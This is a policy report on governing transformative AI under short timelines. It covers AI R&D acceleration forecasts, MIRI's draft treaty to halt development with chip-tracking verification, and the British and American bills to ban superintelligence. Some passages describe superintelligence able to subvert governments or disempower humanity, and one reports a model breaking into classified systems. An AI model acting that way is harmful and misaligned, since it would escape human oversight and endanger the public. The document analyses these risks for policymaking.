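# Governing AI that could reshape the world within a decade: what advocacy and research organisations propose

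## Short timelines and why they change the policy problem

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. People who hold short timelines think it will probably arrive within about ten years, and perhaps within two or three. Many policy organisations now plan for that case, and their proposals to governments range from a treaty that halts AI development to preparations that restrict nothing. Nearly all of these proposals depend on how much time governments have before transformative AI arrives. Forecasters' estimates of that time differ by decades, partly because they read the evidence differently and partly because they are forecasting different events.

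### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so it can arrive before or after either. A company could have AGI in its data centre for some time before hospitals and ministries changed much, and AI well short of AGI might still transform an economy if enough people used it.

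Automated AI research means AI systems designing and training their successors. It gets so much attention because of a feedback loop in which a better AI researcher produces a better AI, which is in turn a better researcher. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability driven by that loop. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, cites economic models in which the loop packs many years of progress into months. A related phrase, recursive self-improvement, has no settled meaning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses it for any process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI, which is already happening. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that builds its own successor with no human involved, which nobody has reported.

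The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, mostly forecasts automated research. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They call a further milestone "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

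The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters"), uses a stricter test for AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that could run a research laboratory without people but was only a mediocre tax lawyer would fail this test. The AI Futures Project expects AGI to follow soon after automated research, because the automated researchers would work on building better AI. Someone who doubts this can expect automated research soon and still think AGI is a long way off.

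### How far apart the dates are

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Readers often mistook the year in the title for the expected date.

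Those medians have moved a good deal since. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a July podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up, he gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027, with a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Their forecasts are conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing development.

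They moved mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable models. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

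Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In their previous forecasts, published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model-based one had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. Simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a smaller speed-up, of 1.2, in May 2026. They published in a hurry and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

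These dates are uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were 1.3 times the historical one, or 3 times. With models from all developers included, the figure of 1.9 drops to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. That may well be right, but it means the most consequential forecast in the field depends on an estimate that outsiders can't fully check.

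Other close observers moved in the same direction without going as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and thinks some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. He reports that Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to Head Topics' Japanese report *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026).

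The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much longer timelines. Surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If this happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065; superforecasters gave 2047. People tend to quote the 2050 figure without the condition. Multiplying survey medians is crude, but it suggests an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Panelists were also predicting one another's views, which is easy to misreport. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post for the panel, after an error over that kind of framing came to light.

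Two other answers from the panel make its median date of 2050 for AGI less reassuring. Asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040, experts on average gave 24% to "technology of the millennium", the class of agriculture, and 11% to the level above it. Together, that is roughly a one-in-three chance of something arguably on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The experts also expected the length of software task that AI completes with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. Where the panel's forecasts can be checked, they have so far tended to be too slow, and the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

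80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable. The review concluded that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, which is not enough reason to expect it.

### What the tests can still measure

Much of the argument about pace goes back to a measure that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and then run AI models on the same set. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A one-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work for an hour or do every job that a person could do in an hour.

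METR reported on 20 November 2026 that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If that continued, models would handle tasks as long as a working year by the middle of 2028. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure". A test can no longer tell models apart once they pass most of its longest tasks, so METR has had to add much longer tasks and some with no clear right answer.

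The models did poorly on that second kind of work. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful; the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A plausible reason for the split is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success over repeated attempts. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but there is no quick automatic way to check whether a research direction is a good choice.

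Data from inside companies show the same gap. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A week-long horizon on METR's tasks evidently does not carry over to work at OpenAI. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that the famous extrapolations badly overstate both what AI can do in real work and how fast it is improving. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

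Naam's point about the level seems right. The trend is less comforting, since OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and doubled in seven months. Nobody has settled whether judgment will improve at a similar pace or slow everything else down, and the forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on that.

### How lead time enters policy

A law can't protect anyone until someone has drafted it, a legislature has passed it and an agency has hired staff to enforce it. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), points out that the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass. Whether that is slow depends on how quickly AI advances.

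Suppose that each year, if transformative AI has not yet arrived, it has the same chance of arriving. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that it has still not arrived halves every *m* years, so after *t* years it is 2^(−t/m). The chance that it arrives before a measure that takes *t* years is therefore 1 − 2^(−t/m).

| Years until the measure works | Median wait 2 years | Median wait 6 years | Median wait 24 years |
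|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| 3 | 65% | 29% | 8% |
| 5 | 82% | 44% | 13% |

If the median forecast is two years, a law that takes three years will more likely than not come too late, and getting the same protection in one year cuts that risk by 36 percentage points. If the median is 24 years, the same speed-up cuts it by about 5 points. This is why people with short timelines favour instruments that work fast, such as executive orders or company commitments, and accept rough drafting, while those who expect gradual change see little reason to.

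The formula assumes the same chance of AGI every year, which is a simplification. With a median of 24 years, it gives a 25% chance of AGI by about 2036 and a 75% chance by 2074. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, even assuming that AGI comes this century, put those dates at 2039 and 2065, so they see less risk in the next few years than the formula implies. The AI Futures Project expects AI progress to speed up further progress, so its yearly chance would rise steeply at first. Policy can also change *m*. A measure that slows development gives every later measure more time, which is part of the case for the AI Futures Project's plan, a negotiated slowdown.

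CFG wants governments to move faster, but it also says the AI Act may be premature, because the law may lock institutions into a course that does not fit how AI develops and will be difficult to amend. The Act largely leaves out defence, disruption of the labour market and the concentration of power, all of which are prominent in CFG's scenarios. Legislators who write rules around this year's systems have to guess which features will matter later. If they guess wrong and transformative AI is 24 years away, companies and regulators may live with the mistake for decades, and the officials who administer the rule will have reasons to defend it. If transformative AI is two years away, legislators will have used their only chance to legislate on a bad rule.

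No single schedule suits both short and longer timelines. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails without a fallback when the crucial events come later. This favours measures that a government can adopt quickly and also revise or withdraw. CFG similarly calls for more technical expertise inside government and for ways to re-examine rules as capabilities change.

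### Who makes the proposals

The organisations behind the proposals do different kinds of work. Campaign groups such as ControlAI press legislators for particular laws. Forecasting groups such as the AI Futures Project estimate AI timelines and write scenarios, and they increasingly recommend policy too. Think tanks such as RAND, the Institute for Progress and CFG write for officials and usually cover several subjects besides AI. Legal institutes such as the Institute for Law and AI study what governments can do under existing law and how new statutes should be worded.

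Their funding matters because AI companies and their critics both have an interest in the answers. The AI Futures Project is a US nonprofit funded entirely by donations and grants, according to a wiki entry, EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. An evaluator can also depend on a company for access, and Anthropic gave METR access on terms that let the company redact anything not already public.

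## A treaty to halt development: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI, with no fixed end date. In November 2025, four members of its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty to bring this about, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They give reasons and precedents for each of its fifteen articles, and offer its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

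Scher and colleagues argue for a halt because they expect companies to build superintelligence before anyone solves alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An automated training process sets the billions of numbers that determine a modern model's behaviour, and nobody can read the model's goals off those numbers or correct them by hand. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods, though Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They do not defend their view of alignment at length, and their paper offers little to persuade a reader who puts the risk at one in a thousand.

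### Who decides, and what the treaty forbids

An Executive Council, at first made up of just the United States and China, would govern the coalition and act only by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would set detailed rules and collect declarations from member states, and either the United States or China could veto the body's decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

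The main limits apply to the amount of computation in a training run, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Their rules are:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must hand over its code and data for review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
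- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. People could keep using those models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds three others that name a ceiling, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. MIRI's team chose a low number because it does not know where the danger starts, and because better methods will get more out of the same computation.

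### Following the chips

Verification means checking that others are keeping an agreement without having to trust them. It looks feasible for this treaty because training frontier AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make.

Inspectors would start counting chips at the factory, recording each one at fabrication and following it through testing, packaging and assembly until it reached a declared data centre. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Any factory inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Taiwan's status complicates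 the plan, but it already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement.

Finding existing chips is harder. The treaty uses NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre chip, as its unit, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely. National authorities would compare owners' declarations with manufacturers' sales records, then look for missing chips using satellite images, electricity data, interviews and searches. Under MIRI's timetable, they would find clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the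 rest within two years. The treaty text gives countries only 120 days for all of this.

At a declared site, inspectors then have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. Training requires much more data traffic between chips than inference (running a finished model), so slow cables between the chips would obstruct training while still allowing inference. Inspectors would also install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to check whether the results matched. If they still could not be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Security features built into the chips might one day replace resident inspectors, though Scher and colleagues expect versions that could resist a capable state to take another two to five years to develop.

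Koopmanschap and Barten judge this part of the scheme technically sufficient, because in the worst case inspectors can cut the power. But it is out of date in one respect, because Scher and colleagues designed it mainly to catch the training of new models. In August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. METR assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and guessed that AI accounted for most of the company's recent acceleration, which suggests that existing models now can. A treaty signed today would leave such models running, so inspectors would have to check what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues don't know how hard it would be to check what models are working on, but they expect it to be more invasive than checking for training.

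### What a hidden project could still do

The 16-chip limit makes sense only if a cluster of that size would take impractically long to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If each chip does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, sixteen chips would take about five years. Scher and colleagues assume a more capable violator, who uses less precise arithmetic to double the chip's top speed and achieves half of that speed in practice. Each chip then does about 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second, and sixteen would reach the ceiling in about two years. The table uses their assumption.

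| Cluster size in H100s | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours |

A two-year training run is long enough to discourage most people. But the limit on further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could reach in ten weeks, or in six months at the slower speed. Someone with those chips and a freely downloadable model could break this rule without owning anything the treaty requires them to register. The authorities might take two years to find a cluster of just under 100 chips, which could reach the main ceiling about six times in those two years.

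A state could hide much more. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably pick out data centres above about 10,000 H100s, mostly by their cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the chillers look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. A classifier they examined, which identifies data centres in satellite images, detected every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the 10,000-chip scale, and missed all four below. They do not rule out a government concealing a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that most of the rest are traceable too, which leaves about a million unaccounted for.

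A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass the ceiling in little more than a day. In a year it could perform about 3×10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Cameras in declared data centres would not detect such a site, so detection would depend heavily on people. Even a secret site needs builders, electricians and researchers, and the treaty would void their non-disclosure agreements and offer asylum to informants and their families. This is a deterrent, but nobody can predict how well it would work inside a military programme.

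The problem gets worse over time if the world keeps adding computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals in which growing compute lets a secret project catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds for 18.9 months. Verified, matched safety research extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These figures rest on one set of assumptions and are not forecasts, but MIRI's team is planning for a halt that might last decades. Its treaty allows the council to cap annual chip production but doesn't require it to. If Gan is right about the mechanism, a long halt would need that cap from the start.

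### Why the treaty restricts research

More efficient algorithms could make any limit on computation ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years sixteen chips could achieve the result of the two-year run in about twelve weeks, and in four years a training run at the legal ceiling could achieve what takes 8×10^25 FLOP today. A single invention can also bring a sudden gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

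The draft treaty would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered chips, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The Technical Body would sort such work into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited work, and each would set its own penalties. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

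Chip monitoring can do little to enforce the restrictions on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a follow-up by the treaty's lead author, cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight is half the number at which a cluster would have to be registered. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a secret group would eventually want a large cluster, where inspectors would read the training code and look for unfamiliar methods. Scher lists 28 possible measures for catching the earlier stages, including interviews, whistleblower rewards, automated code review, sting operations and polygraphs. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the most promising ways to find covert projects.

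Scher also guesses that making this research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a twenty-year halt with effort at 10% would still allow two years' worth of ordinary progress, and the computation needed would fall ninefold. That might be tolerable, but progress may fall less than effort, since a tenth of the researchers could well find more than a tenth of the ideas, especially the easy ones. The estimate also covers only human effort. AI systems that can do the research are easy to copy and need no salary, and Scher concedes that once they exist, a secret project needs only computing power.

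A ban on publishing and teaching also restricts speech, so in the United States it would raise First Amendment questions. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Congress would be applying this untested doctrine to AI research, a field whose main conferences draw about 70,000 people.

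It would also be hard to distinguish general methods from applications. The transformer first appeared in a paper about machine translation, which looks like an application. An official reviewing the research in advance would probably have approved it, and a reviewer strict enough to stop it would also have to stop much harmless work. Scher admits that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict, and that governments could use some of his measures for political repression.

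### Enforcement, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

A country that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. The council can then order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, any member with credible evidence may take what the treaty calls Protective Actions: cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members agree in advance not to retaliate, provided the action is proportionate and ends when the threat does. All this also applies to countries outside the treaty. A country may leave with a year's notice, but it must first surrender or disable its AI chip clusters.

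Enforcement would work better against small countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most. Inspectors may visit a suspected site at short notice only if the council agrees by consensus, so either country could block a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the inspected state no right to refuse, although no country has yet requested such an inspection. In practice, each power would rely on its own spies and on the threat of force against the other. The paper's military precedents are strikes on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

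Scher and colleagues draw on arms control throughout. They argue that past treaties show such mechanisms to be politically and practically possible, but acknowledge that this does not prove they would work for AI. The record of the non-proliferation treaty supports that caution. Governments generally credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states low, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining, and North Korea built them after leaving. Four failures in half a century is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but MIRI's team thinks the world must not allow even one superintelligence to be built.

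The two technologies also differ in ways that make AI harder to control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it is difficult to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, because it can also show where a policy that worked for uranium would fail for chips. She adds that nuclear history has made radical proposals easier to discuss, since for a few years after 1944 serious people considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

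That idea became the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. MIRI's draft avoids this problem with China by giving it an equal vote, but not with other countries, because the United States and China would decide what the others may build. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The American and Chinese governments do not yet see superintelligence as that kind of shared danger. Scher and colleagues argue that they would if they understood it, so the treaty depends on first persuading both governments.

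### The case against cheaper plans

Much of the paper responds to calls for less drastic measures. A ban in one country, such as the laws that ControlAI campaigns for, would bind only companies there. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced it elsewhere, the pause might last a couple of years.

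The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that if governments wait for clearer signs of danger, those signs may come too late. Once a company has trained a model that can do serious harm or automate AI research, governments have to control every copy and every use of it. Chips also spread in the meantime. Registering only new chips would be simpler than hunting for old ones, which will soon be a small share of the total. But the institute says the shrinking share doesn't help, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever fraction of the world's supply that is.

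Scher and colleagues doubt some researchers' hope that early AGI could solve the alignment problem for us during a short pause. They argue that such an AI might not be able to solve it, and that we would have to trust or control the AI before knowing how to align it. They are equally doubtful about relying on better defences, since some attacks, perhaps with engineered viruses, take far fewer resources to mount than to stop.

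Each of these arguments concerns a route to superintelligence that a less demanding plan would leave open. But the treaty could also fail. If governments would not sign it, a weaker agreement that they would accept might reduce the danger more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially. Their insistence on a halt lasting decades makes most sense if alignment is very hard, but they argue for that claim less than for any other part of their case.

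The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that its treaty would have drawbacks. People would forgo whatever benefits more capable AI might have brought, the United States would give up its lead, and AI companies and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could use the registers of chips and researchers for authoritarian ends. The institute argues that the present course carries a worse risk of authoritarianism, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. But they could control it only if someone had learned to align it, and the institute thinks this is unlikely to happen in time. If the institute is right about alignment, the treaty's surveillance should be weighed mainly against the risk of extinction, rather than the risk of rule by a tiny group.

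### Getting in and getting out

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. An appendix describes how governments might work up to it in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to strike first at critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks. Both countries begin to track chips and study verification.
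2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test the methods for checking how chips are used.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. The world spends the time on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Someone builds superintelligence safely.

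The appendix presents this as one hypothetical path and gives no dates. MIRI seems unsure about a gradual approach. In a note, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the text on the website of a book by two MIRI leaders, advises against smaller steps that let research continue for now, because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". Slow diplomacy does look hopeless if timelines are short. The first START treaty on nuclear arsenals took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the median wait for transformative AI is two years and the yearly chance stays constant, the probability that it arrives within nine years is about 96%. On those odds, the treaty is useful mainly as a text to have ready if some shock changes leaders' minds, which is one of the uses MIRI has in mind.

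The halt would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that evidence of this might include several years in which researchers had repeatedly solved alignment problems, wide agreement that their methods work, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the AI. They leave the details open, and none of the treaty's fifteen articles contains a test for ending the halt. Any amendment would need the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could single-handedly keep the halt in force, whatever the evidence by then.

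## Bans in national law: ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence in national law first, then combine those laws into an international ban. MIRI's draft treaty would instead start with an agreement between the United States and China. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The group thinks it could arrive before 2030 and that nobody knows how to control it. ControlAI says it would leave other AI development alone. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, calls AI in general vital for defence, science and the economy in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

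Two bills to ban superintelligence are now before legislatures, one in London and one in Washington. Both would cover much more than superintelligence, mainly because it is hard to prohibit something nobody has built.

### The British bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page, the group wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's published text, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate an AI system that can seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Developers who acted recklessly would be guilty even if they never meant to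 build such a system.

The bill would also control three kinds of "precursor" to superintelligence:

- **Resources**, which must include compute. The large suppliers would record who buys it, how much and for what known purpose, and any supplier would have to report suspected offences.
- **Skills**, meaning the ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people into serious harm, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering training data, so that their models do not get materially better at these.
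- **Accelerants**, which must include automated AI research. Working towards it would be a crime in itself.

The Home Secretary would enforce these rules. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's models without letting the company observe. The Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if the company had broken no law. Individuals who developed superintelligence or automated AI research would face up to life in prison, and companies that did so would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Courts would normally order the destruction of the models, code and hardware involved. Developers could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence.

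In ControlAI's text, the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions cites the wrong subsection, so it applies to the Home Secretary's duty to review them. Parliament could easily correct this, but the bill is unlikely to get that far. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law without government support, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government has refused its support. It does not consider a ban the "right approach", though it is exploring narrower measures on national security. Sobel accepts in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself, but he hopes it will make ministers confront the problem.

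### The American bill, and ControlAI's own draft

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of what they would ban. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

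A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, monitor frontier models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) explains that a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

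The pause would affect the industry much sooner. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would generally cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not already released. A president who disliked the pause could therefore shorten it by appointing people quickly and adopting weak rules, while a Congress that declined to fund the department could prolong it for years.

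Sanders introduced the Senate version on 23 September 2026 and Casar the House version the next day, and both bills are in committee. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers them unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but reports that several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the proposal, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Some safety campaigners are more hesitant. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach" (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

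ControlAI has a separate draft bill for the United States, which Miotti says he has shown to congressional offices of both parties. In his outline, the bill would prohibit superintelligence but let AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. He does not say how it defines superintelligence, who would enforce it or what the penalties would be, and he names no sponsor. ControlAI claims the bill is narrow, but that is hard to judge until it publishes these details.

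### Defining something nobody has built

A criminal law has to specify in advance what people may not do. Legislators can define superintelligence by what the system can do, by the compute used to train it, or by the research that might lead to it.

ControlAI's real concern is capability, but capability is difficult to predict before training. If a company builds a model and only then discovers that it can overpower the police, the company has, by ControlAI's own account, already lost control of it. The definition can also catch the wrong systems. The British wording does not mention intelligence, so it might cover a narrow program that was very good at disabling police networks. In an essay for the online magazine Persuasion, Miotti cites an American general as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the classified systems it was tried on within hours. If that is accurate,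 a prosecutor might argue that an existing model meets the British test.

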